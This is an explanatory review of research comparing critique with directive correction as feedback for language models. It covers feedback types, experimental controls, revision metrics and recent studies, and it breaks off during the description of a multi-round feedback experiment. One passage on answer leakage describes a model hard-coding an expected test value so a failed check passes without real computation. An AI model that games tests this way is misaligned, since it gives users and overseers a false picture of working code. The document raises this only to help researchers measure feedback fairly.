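# Critique and Directive Correction as Feedback for Training AI Systems

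## What counts as critique and what counts as correction

Critique and directive correction are two kinds of feedback on a language model's output. A critique assesses an answer and often explains what is wrong with it, while a directive correction gives what the model should do or write instead. Developers use both to get a better second answer within a conversation or to train the model to make fewer mistakes later. Researchers have tried to find out which works better, but the comparison is difficult because much of the text they label "critique" also contains a correction.

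### How a language model learns, and what self-correction is

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The next token depends on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes the usual order of training as pretraining, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on human preferences.

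In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Nobody comments on its predictions, since the text already shows what came next. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same prediction task with a much smaller set of prompts and good answers, so the model learns to imitate those answers.

Preference training uses comparisons and does not need an example answer to imitate. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training on this preference pair makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards answers with higher rewards. The reward can come from a checker that compares the final result with an answer key, or from a reward model, a second model trained on many comparisons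 to score answers. OpenAI combined these methods in InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. It first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then trained a reward model on ranked pairs of answers, then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model.

Self-correction happens later, while the model is in use. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using language models to refine a language model's responses during inference (while the model is answering), possibly with outside tools or knowledge. The paper divides the typical procedure into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. Some methods, called direct revision, skip the feedback and have the model write a second version. The paper also sorts feedback by its source. Intrinsic self-correction relies only on the model's own assessment.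 Other methods use external information, such as the output of a program or a web search, and some use oracle information, such as the known right answer. Experiments that use oracle information deserve suspicion, because someone who already has the right answer has little need for a model to find it.

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes the same process as three functions. A language model *M* maps a task *x* to an answer *ŷ*. A critic *C* maps the task and the answer to feedback, *c* = *C*(*x*, *ŷ*). A refiner *R* uses the task, answer and feedback to produce a new answer, *R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *c*). One model can fill all three roles. Critique and correction differ in what *c* contains, and the notation allows anything from a single bit to a complete solution.

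### Six kinds of feedback

Suppose a model is asked what an $80 item costs after a shop cuts the price by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. The model answers in two lines. Line 1: "25% of $80 is $20, so the price falls to $60." Line 2: "Then it rises by 25%, which is $20, so it is back at $80." The right answer is $75, because the rise applies to $60 and comes to $15. A reviewer could write any of the following.

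1. A verdict, which judges the answer as right or wrong, or better or worse: "Your answer is wrong."
2. The location of the fault: "The mistake is in line 2."
3. An explanation of the fault: "Line 2 assumes that two equal percentages are equal amounts of money, but they are percentages of different prices."
4. A direction of change, which indicates which way to move without supplying the new text: "The increase in line 2 should be smaller."
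5. A local correction, which rewrites only the faulty part of the model's own answer: "In line 2, the rise is 25% of $60, which is $15." (The model still has to add $15 to $60.)
6. A full correction: "25% of $80 is $20, which leaves $60. 25% of $60 is $15. The item costs $75."

Verdicts, locations and explanations are non-directive, because they give information about the fault but leave the model to work out the repair. Directions of change, local corrections and full corrections are directive, because they contain at least part of the repair. A full correction can be written independently of the model's attempt, for example for a textbook's answer key. It is then a reference solution, and the model has to find its own mistake by comparing its attempt with that solution.

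Real feedback tends to mix critique and correction. Ellis (2009), writing about language teaching, says corrective feedback can consist of an indication that the learner made an error, the correct form, information about the nature of the error, or any combination of these. Feedback in language model research is mixed too. In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) sorted earlier work by what its feedback contained: information about the learner's answer, the goal (a correct answer or an example solution), instructions for the next attempt, or peripheral background. Of the thirteen works in their table that gave a model information about its own answer, six also gave it instructions, and three of those six also supplied a correct answer or example solution. So when one of these papers reports that "feedback" helped, readers can't tell from the word alone which ingredient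 was responsible. Borges and colleagues list this failure to distinguish between kinds of feedback among the field's limitations.

Education research uses the word "directive" differently. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, adopts a distinction between directive feedback, which tells a student what needs fixing, and facilitative feedback, which offers comments and suggestions to guide the student's own revision. She classes a discussion of the student's particular error as directive, and gentle guidance and worked examples as facilitative. Under the definitions used here, the error discussion is non-directive as long as it stops short of the repair, and a worked example of the same problem is a full correction. Her review is about people, so its findings need to be tested on models before they can be applied to them.

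### Why direction of change is the borderline case

A comment that gives a direction of change can look exactly like a complaint. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who finds a coffee too hot. The remark describes a fault, but it is also an instruction to make the next cup cooler, though it doesn't specify by how much. If the customer instead says the temperature is "not quite right", the barista learns that the problem is temperature, rather than acidity or sweetness, but not whether the next cup should be hotter or cooler. Nie and colleagues call the first remark directional and the second non-directional, and they treat a bare score as less informative than either.

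They also have a mathematical version, which is cleaner. Let a model search for the two numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ that make some hidden function as small as possible. Directional feedback is the derivative of the reward, which shows for each number whether to raise or lower it. Non-directional feedback only names the number that needs changing. In the terms of the list above, that is a location. (What the two kinds did for the models belongs with the other experiments on revision.)

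Language teachers face the same distinction between critique and correction. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa et al., 2025) divides each comment on a learner's sentence into an explanation of what is wrong and why, and an edit suggestion, which covers what to do. Edit suggestions can be direct corrections, which give the exact text ("Change 'eat' to 'ate'"), or hints ("Change 'eat' to the past tense"). Such a hint counts as directive here because it is still an instruction, although the learner has to produce the correct form.

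Even trained people have difficulty with this. Two annotators with English teaching experience labelled the same learner errors for Coyne and colleagues. On whether the suggestion was a direct correction or a hint, they matched in 62% of cases in the first batch and 80% in the third, after they had discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines between batches. (Some of the mismatches are items that only one of the two rejected, so the figures somewhat overstate the difficulty of the label itself.)

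The case for calling feedback on the direction of a change directive seems stronger than the case against, because such feedback removes alternatives. Someone who knows that an increase must be smaller than $20 can rule out $20 and every larger amount. The case against is that the model still has to write the repair and has no answer to copy. But whether feedback specifies a change is a separate question from whether it reveals the answer. The annotation scheme in *What if you said that differently?* (2023) separates the two. It required annotators to give the location, type and description of an error in a model's reasoning, and then an actionable edit that would repair it, but did not let them explicitly reveal the correct answer.

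How much feedback reveals about the correct answer also depends on the task. For a yes-or-no question, the verdict "wrong" reveals the right answer, so the model can switch to it without understanding its mistake. The same verdict leaves three possible answers to a four-option question and rules out almost nothing for an essay. An explanation can in effect become a correction too. Once the reviewer of the $80 problem adds that the second percentage is a percentage of $60, only multiplication remains.

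### Content is one thing and form is another

Whether feedback is directive can vary independently of whether it is open-ended, meaning free text, or in a fixed form, such as a score or a choice between two answers. People often confuse the two distinctions because scores are usually verdicts and corrections usually come as text.

| | Fixed in form | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive | a score; a preference label | a paragraph on why line 2 fails |
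| Directive | the letter of the right option; an edit to apply with one click | a rewritten paragraph; a note to cut a sentence |

A preference label is among the least directive kinds of feedback. Borges and colleagues point out that ranking answer A above answer B reveals little about how good either one is and nothing about how to improve them. A rewritten paragraph is fully directive and as free in form as the original. Short notes can also be directive. Pan and colleagues quote "remove unsourced claim" as an edit suggestion that a text-editing model learned to generate.

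Feedback written in words isn't necessarily more informative than a number. In *LLF-Bench*, a set of test environments in which a program learns from language feedback, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) show that ordinary reinforcement learning fits their scheme if the feedback reads "You've received a reward of X." That sentence contains the same information as the number alone. Researchers using these environments can separately switch on and off three types of content: how well the program is currently doing, why its past behaviour was bad, and what it should do or avoid in future. Experiments need that sort of control. If written corrections outperform preference labels, the result may be due to the correction or to the much larger amount of information that free text carries, and the experiment can't separate the two. Comparing written corrections with written explanations can separate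 them, at least if the texts are of similar length and accuracy.

### Hard cases

A failed software test is harder to classify. Suppose the task is now to write a function that computes the price after the cut and the rise, and a test runs the function on 80. A test report that reads "failed" is a verdict, and an error message with a line number adds a location. Many testing tools also print something like "expected 75, got 80". In the word problem, that message would have revealed the answer, 75. Here the answer is the code, and the message contains no code, so it is still non-directive feedback, a verdict with evidence. However, the model can use the message to write a function that returns 75 whenever the input is 80, which passes the test without computing the price. This is answer leakage, an apparent gain that comes from copying an answer out of the feedback.

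"Are you sure?" makes no claim about the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give it as an example of a user asking for clarification, which they categorize separately from pointing out an error. In the real chats they annotated by hand, they found 101 pieces of feedback, of which 24 asked for clarification, 18 pointed out an error with some correcting information, and 13 pointed out an error with none. (Their "with correction" category includes information about either the error or how to fix it, so some of those 18 may be explanations rather than corrections in the sense used here.) On its own, the question is a weak hint of doubt, weaker than a verdict. But if a researcher asks it only after wrong answers, it becomes a verdict, because being asked shows that the answer was wrong. The researcher has then given the model oracle information. The question carries no such signal if it follows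 every answer, right or wrong.

A leading question such as "Isn't 25% of $60 only $15?" is easier to classify. It counts as directive because it contains a local correction, and the classification depends on what the feedback contains, not on its grammar or politeness. A tutor may have good reasons to prefer the question to a direct statement. But if a researcher classifies such questions as hints and then reports that hints work as well as corrections, the comparison shows very little, because those hints contain corrections.

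Directive feedback can be wrong. Suppose the reviewer writes, "Line 1 is wrong. 25% of $80 is $25, so the price falls to $55." This is a local correction, but it is false, and a model that follows it replaces a correct line with a wrong one and keeps the original mistake in line 2. Non-directive feedback can also fail, by condemning a correct answer or blaming the wrong step. A checklist of critique failures in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) includes criticism of a sentence that has no flaw, an inaccurate description of a real flaw, a suggested revision that introduces new problems, and a reasonable suggestion that would not necessarily improve the answer. The last two can arise only if the feedback proposes a change, so the additional content in directive feedback gives it more ways to go wrong.

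### Four uses of feedback

The same sentence of feedback can do quite different work depending on where it goes, and the evidence covers four uses.

The simplest use of feedback is as context for a revision. The feedback goes into the prompt and the model writes a second answer, with no change to its parameters. Pan and colleagues call this post-hoc correction and note that it doesn't require access to the parameters, so it works with a commercial model that the user can only query. Any improvement lasts only for that conversation, so the next user who asks about the $80 price gets the unchanged model.

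Developers can also use feedback for fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate text. They can train directly on a full correction by pairing it with the original prompt. If the feedback is an explanation, they can have a model use it to revise its answer and then train on the revision, or they can train on the explanation itself so that the model learns to write critiques. If the feedback is only a verdict, they can have the model produce many answers and train on just the good ones, a strategy that Pan and colleagues call self-training.

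The third use is as a reward or a preference. Here the form of the feedback begins to matter, because the training algorithm needs something it can optimise, typically a number or a pair of answers. A verdict can be used as it is, but a paragraph of criticism has to be converted first. It can be reduced to a score, which leaves out its reasons, or used to produce a better answer, which is then paired with the original as a preference pair.

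The last use avoids that loss by giving the written feedback only to a self-teacher, a copy of the model being trained. In self-distillation, training then moves the model towards what the copy would have produced with the feedback. Like imitation and reward, this changes the parameters, so the natural measure of success is how well the model does on new problems without feedback. If a reviewer supplies the answer "$75", the model's second answer to the $80 problem is sure to improve, but a study that scores only that revision doesn't test whether the model can then get a $120 price right on its own.

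## The arguments for each kind of feedback and how to test them

A reviewer has to decide what feedback on the $80 price will help the model get the $120 price right next week. The arguments for critique and for correction are mostly claims about how models learn, so experiments can test what each argument predicts.

### The case for critique

The main argument for using critique in training is that the model writes the corrected answer itself. A language model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability. A textbook solution may order the steps differently and use phrases that the model would hardly ever produce. Fine-tuning on that solution raises the probability of all of it, including the parts unrelated to the mistake. In the $80 problem, the model's own revision would probably keep line 1 and correct line 2. A textbook solution might multiply 80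 by 0.75 and then by 1.25, so training on it would push the model towards a new method when the old one needed only one change. The extra parameter changes could also make the model worse at something else it does well.

This argument supports training on the model's own revisions more than it supports critique, because a local correction also leaves most of the model's text in place, and a model can write its own revision after reading a full correction. To test the premise, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on its own revisions and another on equally accurate solutions from other sources. If the second copy does at least as well on new problems and loses no more performance on unrelated tasks, then staying close to the model's own text has little benefit.

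Explanations also apply to other cases. The remark that two equal percentages can be different amounts of money holds for every price, and the same point applies to wages and populations, whereas "$75" answers one question about one item. But a full correction also shows the method, and models learn a great deal from examples without being told the rule. So the premise has to be that a stated rule transfers better than a worked example of it. A researcher could test this with problems increasingly different from the original, such as one about the same shop with other numbers, and then one about a town that loses 10% of its people and later grows by 10%. If models trained with explanations do no better than models trained with corrections on problems like the one about the town, the premise is wrong.

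Finally, a critic may be able to spot errors that it could not repair. In the $80 problem, the rise is a quarter of a smaller number than the cut, so the price can't be back at $80, and a critic can notice that without working out the correct answer of $75. If this is common, accurate critiques will be available for hard problems where nobody has an accurate correction. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them only for tasks that are exceptionally easy to check. One of their examples is a request to name politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. Another is a puzzle in which the player has to reach 24 from four given numbers, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check with arithmetic. Their survey dates from 2024 and covers much weaker models than today's, so the list of such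 tasks may have grown. The premise would fail if a model did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on problems that it can't solve.

### The case for correction

Corrections carry more information than critiques. Suppose a question has four equally likely options. Learning which is right removes log₂4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, while learning that one is wrong removes only log₂4 − log₂3, or about 0.4 bits. The gap is usually far larger for free text. A capable reader can also recover much of a critique by comparing the correction with the original answer, but can't always work out the correction from a critique.

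However, some of the extra information applies to only one problem. A researcher could give one group of models an explanation and another group the same explanation followed by the corrected lines. If the added lines improve the revised answers but don't change performance on new problems, they gave the models an answer but no further skill. That result would refute the premise as a claim about learning, but not about revision.

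A model may also be unable to act on a critique. If it never learned somebody's date of birth, telling it that the date is wrong won't help, and explaining why won't help much either. This is less clear for reasoning problems. Kamoi and colleagues find wide agreement in earlier studies that models can refine their answers when the feedback is reliable, and they conclude that the bottleneck is producing such feedback. This counts only somewhat against the premise that models can't act on critiques, because the reliable feedback in those studies often came from a search engine or an answer key and so could contain the repair. Clearer evidence against the premise would be a model that repairs as many errors after accurate explanations that contain no part of the repair as it does after corrections.

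The model may also misread the critique. "Line 2 assumes that two equal percentages are equal amounts of money" could lead it to change the second percentage from 25% to 20%, when the mistake is in the price the percentage applies to. A model that misreads a critique will change the wrong thing, while one that lacks the skill will try the right change and get it wrong. If people sorted the failed revisions that followed accurate critiques and found almost none in which the model had changed the wrong thing, misreading would not be a serious reason to prefer corrections.

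### Evidence from human learners

Shute credits the distinction between directive and facilitative feedback to Black and Wiliam (1998). Their review, *Assessment and Classroom Learning*, describes a pooled analysis of 607 measured effects of feedback on people. The average effect was a gain of 0.4 standard deviations, but roughly two in five effects were negative. In another pooled analysis described in the review, feedback with details of the correct answer worked better than feedback that only marked answers right or wrong. Shute says directive feedback may help beginners more than facilitative feedback. She also describes an experiment on verbal analogies by Phye and Sanders, in which students who received the correct answer remembered more than students who received general advice, but did not do significantly better on a transfer task. Language teachers have a similar choice between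 a recast, which repeats the learner's sentence in correct form ("Yes, she goes home" after "She go home"), and a prompt, which pushes the learner to fix it. One objection to recasts is that the learner may only repeat the teacher's words.

*Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 329 students in a university design and programming course. The students wrote study materials, such as multiple-choice questions, and received one of three types of AI-generated feedback. Directive feedback proposed changes, sometimes with replacement wording. Metacognitive feedback asked students to reflect, for instance on whether a question made sense without its options. Hybrid feedback did both. Students revised their work in 21.1% of cases after directive feedback, 12.1% after metacognitive feedback and 27.5% after hybrid feedback.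 The metacognitive rate was significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Neither the quality of the final work nor the students' confidence in it differed significantly between groups. But most students in every group changed nothing, so the quality scores mainly compare unrevised work. The hybrid comments were also longer, averaging 134 words against 83 for the directive ones.

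These studies of students don't settle the question for models. The trial's clearest result is about whether students bothered to revise, but a model told to revise will nearly always write something. Black and Wiliam describe people who respond to a gap between their work and the standard by giving up, lowering the standard or denying the gap, and they report that feedback tends to do harm when it draws attention to the self and away from the task. These findings are about motivation, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by a calculation over the tokens of thousands of texts at a time, which is not how students learn. The human results are useful mainly as a source of hypotheses, such as that weaker models gain more from corrections, or that a correct answer improves memory for the problem without improving transfer.

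### A fair comparison

To compare explanations with corrections, a researcher can have one model answer each problem in a set once and use those answers in every condition, so that only the feedback text varies. One person should write all the feedback, the texts should be similar in length and accuracy, and a second reader should check that no explanation contains the correction. The comparison also needs control conditions.

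| Condition | What the model receives for the $80 problem | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | a request to answer again | the effect of a second look |
| Resampling | the original problem, several times over | the effect of extra attempts at equal cost |
| Bare answer | "$75" | the effect of knowing the result |
| Explanation | the false assumption in line 2 | the effect of knowing the fault |
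| Local correction | the repaired line 2 | the effect of a partial repair |
| Full correction | both lines, worked correctly | the effect of a complete repair |

Resampling is easy to leave out as a comparison, and Kamoi and colleagues found that many studies had not compared self-correction with a strong enough alternative. An answer, a critique and a revision take three calls to a model. A researcher could instead use three calls to generate independent answers and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. If self-consistency does better, the written feedback wasn't worth the computation. For trained models, an equal comparison uses the same number of problems and training steps, and the same amount of computation to prepare the training texts.

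The bare answer shows how large a gain copying alone can produce. The researcher can check for answer leakage more directly by putting a false result, say $65, into some of the feedback and counting how often the revision ends in $65. She can also keep the feedback on the $80 item and ask for the price of the $120 one. She should report the accuracy of the revised answers separately from unaided performance, because averaging the two could hide a gain that comes only from copying.

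Kamoi and colleagues arrive at similar requirements in their survey of self-correction. They separate three questions that papers often treat as one: whether a model can improve its best answers on its own, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. A test of the first two must start from the best answers the model can produce with the available resources. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, did not meet this requirement in some tasks, because the prompts for the initial answers contained faulty instructions or examples and the prompts for the corrections did not. Other studies let the model use a search engine only when correcting, although it could have searched before answering. Kamoi and colleagues call such comparisons unfair. They call a method unrealistic if it uses oracle information,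 and say it can't be used to answer any of the three questions.

That last rule needs some care when comparing explanations with corrections. The comparison may have to use oracle information, since somebody must know the right answer to write accurate feedback. The experiment can still show how well a model uses good feedback, but it can't show that the model would have found the mistake without help.

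### Counting the answers that revision breaks

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right and then revises all its answers. It fixes 15 of the 60 wrong answers but spoils 9 of the 40 right ones, which leaves 46 right, a gain of 6. If the researcher instead uses the answer key to let the model revise only the wrong answers, it still fixes 15 but spoils none, and the measured gain is 15. This is called the stopping error, because the researcher uses the key to decide when the model should stop revising, which a user without a key can't do. According to Kamoi and colleagues, RCI, another 2023 method of self-critique, exempted correct answers from revision in this way. The exemption hides how often revision turns right answers into wrong ones, and Huang and colleagues found that revision could lower accuracy.

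The exempted score is close to a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. With the exemption, a problem counts as solved if either the first answer or the revision is right, so the 55% in the example should face pass@2 for two independent answers. If the model has a 40% chance on every problem, pass@2 is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, and the revision procedure did worse than simply trying again. If instead it has an 80% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 40%, but pass@2 is only 48%. So the researcher has to measure the baseline and can't infer it from the average. The usual estimate samples *n* answers to a problem, counts the *c* correct ones, and computes

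pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 10 answers, 4 of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or two thirds. The researcher then averages over the problems.

Pass@k overstates what a user gets, because someone still has to pick out the correct answer. The metric is more useful for interpreting training. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@100 unchanged, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and there is little sign that it can solve new ones.

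A better way to report revision is to give the repairs and the breakages separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, define two rates for this. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that the final answer is right given that the first was right, and the critique score (CS) is the probability that the final answer is right given that the first was wrong. Accuracy after revision is then a weighted sum:

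final accuracy = (initial accuracy × CL) + ((1 − initial accuracy) × CS).

In the example, CL is 31/40 and CS is 15/60, which gives 0.4 × 0.775 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.46. (The name "critique score" is a little misleading. It measures successful repair, and the standard procedure in the paper simply asks the question again, with no written critique.)

Whether revision raises accuracy depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% after revision. The model corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few wrong answers to correct that it lost more right answers than it gained. The accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

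Yang and colleagues also found that prompts that raised one rate tended to lower the other. Averaged over three test sets, a prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B-Instruct to find errors raised its CS (the share of wrong answers it corrected) from 29.3% to 48.7% and lowered its CL (the share of right answers it kept) from 90.9% to 67.8%. If those rates held on every test, a model that started with 40 right answers out of 100 would end with about 56 under the critical prompt and 54 under the neutral one. A model that started with 80 would end with about 64 and 79. Critical feedback can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how hard the test is, so a comparison of critique with correction has to include feedback on right answers.

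Training can teach a model to switch its answer almost every time, whether or not the first answer was right. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on examples in which the first answer was always wrong and the second always right. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the resulting model corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones. When the training data also included right answers to be kept, revision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates don't show whether an answer stays wrong because the model sticks to it or because the problem is too hard for the model.

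### How much of a gain could be chance

A model's score would be somewhat different on another set of problems, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be. For a score *p* on *n* independent problems, with one answer to each, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that solves half of 30 problems has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 18 points either way. Kara and Ersoy's comparison of feedback types in self-distillation used a test of that size. Sampling many answers to each problem gives a steadier score on those 30 problems but doesn't make them more representative of mathematics.

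A comparison on the same problems should use the answers that changed between right and wrong. In the example, 24 answers changed, 15 for the better and 9 for the worse. The gain is 6 points, with a standard error of √(15 + 9 − 6²/100)/100, or 4.9 points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that revision helps. With the stopping error, the same data show 15 improvements and no losses, which looks conclusive. With 1,000 problems and the same rates, the standard error of the gain without the stopping error would fall to 1.5 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gain. Experiments that train a model also vary between runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different scores, and a larger test set does not reduce this variation.

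## Revising an answer with feedback from outside

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that about 10% of 159,134 user queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, contained requests to revise an answer. Some users specify the change they want, and others only make it clear that they aren't satisfied. Either way, the model's parameters stay fixed, so the practical question is how much feedback the model needs from a person, a program or another model to get the second answer right.

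### Which way to move, or only what to move

Nie and colleagues seem to have run the earliest explicit test of this, between June and September 2023, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model had to find the two numbers that made a hidden mathematical function as small as possible.

The experiments used four standard test functions: Booth, McCormick, Rosenbrock and Six-Hump Camel. None has its lowest point at (0, 0), because in early trials the models quickly guessed (0, 0) whatever the problem was. Each trial began at a random point. At every step the model received its earlier guesses and their values, sometimes with feedback, and proposed a new pair of coordinates. There were ten trials of at most ten steps each.

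The Booth function shows what the two kinds of feedback contained. It is

*J*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 7)² + (2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 5)²,

and its lowest value is 0, at (1, 3). Suppose the model guesses (3, 3), where *J* is 20. The reward is −*J*, and its derivative there is −20 for *x*₁ and −16 for *x*₂. The directional feedback, this derivative, would tell the model to lower both numbers. The non-directional feedback would name only one of them, presumably *x*₁, where the slope is steeper. Neither kind specifies how far to go. The directional advice is also partly bad in this case, since *x*₂ is already right. A derivative describes the slope at the current point and doesn't reveal where the lowest point is.

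Nie and colleagues scored the guesses by simple regret and cumulative regret. Simple regret is the gap between the value at the final guess and the lowest possible value. Cumulative regret adds up the gap for the guess at every step, so it also penalises reaching a good answer slowly.

Feedback helped both models. Without feedback, GPT-4 could often improve on its earlier guesses using only the list of past values, while GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point. With feedback, the models' final guesses had about the same simple regret as stochastic gradient descent, a standard numerical method that follows the slope. GPT-4, the stronger model, gained more from feedback, even from the less informative kind, plausibly because it could work out the missing direction from its own past guesses. But its final guesses were further from the best value than GPT-3.5's, which Nie and colleagues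 tentatively attribute to the models choosing their own step sizes and having only ten steps.

They also had the model write its own directional feedback from the history of guesses and values. This worked better than no feedback but less well than the true derivative.

A second task was to write poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line. One model wrote an instruction, and another wrote a poem from it without seeing any earlier attempts. The first model then used feedback on the poem to improve the instruction, for up to ten rounds. Directional feedback gave a line's syllable count and whether the line needed more or fewer. Non-directional feedback gave only the number of lines that broke the rule. That is much weaker than naming a coordinate, because it doesn't locate the fault, and it carries nearly the same information as the reward, which was the share of correct lines. The reported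 results add little to the case for directional feedback, because they compare two procedures and not the two kinds of feedback. The new procedure improved steadily because it kept an instruction only if it scored higher than the last one. Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model reflects on its failures, had no such safeguard.

Both tasks became part of LLF-Bench, which Cheng and colleagues released in December 2023. Its settings separate explanations of good actions from explanations of bad ones, and suggestions from warnings. A suggestion can give the model much more information than a warning. In a navigation game where a room has up to four doors, a suggestion names a door to take, while a warning rules out one and leaves the model to choose among the rest.

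LLF-Bench also randomly varies the wording of its feedback, using roughly 4 to 20 templates for each type. This seems wise. In the function experiment, the prompt followed the feedback with the line "You should incorporate the suggestion", and a model might react differently to another phrasing. The benchmark and the experiment date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so neither shows how much today's models need to be told.

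### The fix, the problem or just "wrong"

In a more recent experiment, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) started with 500 difficult requests from chatbot users, many of them about programming, mathematics or logic, and answers to them from OpenAI's o3. They then had Gemini 3 Flash write four versions of each answer, each with one planted error: swapping cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. This produced 2,000 flawed answers.

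Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three comments on each damaged answer, in the style of a hurried user. The first gave the fix ("Wait, X is actually Y."), which this report calls a local correction. The second pointed to the problem ("Are you sure about X?"), which this report classes as a location or an explanation. The third was a bare verdict ("Nope."). Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with or without a comment, and a stronger model judged whether each revision had repaired the planted error.

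| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| the verdict | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Both models made more repairs when the feedback gave more information. Qwen3-8B gained about half as much from having the problem pointed out as from being given the fix, and Gemini 3 Flash gained about two thirds as much. This agrees with the earlier result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the stronger model made better use of less informative feedback.

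Telling the models what to write helped Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B about equally, measured by the share of failures removed. This removed 68% of the errors that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to repair without a comment (9.3 of 13.7 percentage points) and 62% of Qwen3-8B's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that small models benefit more from feedback, which is true in percentage points, but Gemini 3 Flash had far fewer errors left to repair.

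The difference between giving the fix and pointing to the problem is less certain for the large model. An appendix to the paper has different figures for Gemini 3 Flash, with a success rate of 81.7% without feedback and 90.9% when the comment points to the problem. That gain of 9.2 points is as large as the gain from the fix in the table above. (The small model's figures are also inconsistent. The paper's text puts Qwen3-8B at 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, but its tables have higher figures.) In the same appendix, the bare verdict raised the average slightly but lowered the success rate on reversed causes and effects from 84.8% to 79.6%.

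The planted errors also make correction look easy. Each is a small change to an otherwise strong answer, and a comment that gives the fix often contains the missing words, so the model only has to put them in the right place. Surprisingly, Qwen3-8B still failed about a fifth of the time. Because every answer contained an error, the experiment couldn't show how often the models would damage a good answer after an unjustified complaint.

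Don-Yehiya and colleagues also collected 1,000 comments from real conversations. They tried to leave out matters of personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version from a user who had asked only for a pasta recipe. Giving the model the user's comment raised the share of revisions that resolved the issue from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. This evidence is weaker because the judge decided whether the revision had addressed the comment, which favours a model that has read the comment even when the user is mistaken. The judge also agreed poorly with a human annotator on the real comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

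Scoring the revisions by general preference would have led to the opposite conclusion. The judge also compared pairs of revisions without being told about the planted error. For Gemini 3 Flash, it preferred the revision written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Even when only the revision with feedback had repaired the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions without feedback made relatively more changes to style, such as tone and formatting, and argue that the judge rewarded these changes. They think the same bias explains why Liu and colleagues, who scored revisions with a reward model in an earlier study, found that user feedback did not help. Scoring revisions only by general preference can therefore miss the repairs that feedback made possible.

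### Ten attempts with near-complete guidance

A model might never have made a planted error itself. Its own errors may be harder to repair, since they can come from something it doesn't know or can't do. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on their own errors, giving them about as much help as possible without revealing the answer.

A model attempted a problem, and if its answer was wrong, it received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. It had access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The models were three versions of Meta's Llama (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The nine sets of problems covered competition mathematics, science, trivia and general exams. Two sets required multiplying five-digit numbers, one by the normal rules and one as though the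 digits were hexadecimal (base 16).

The three feedback conditions were:

- a bare verdict, "The answer is wrong!";
- feedback that the model wrote on its own answer after seeing the right answer;
- feedback from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, which also saw the right answer.

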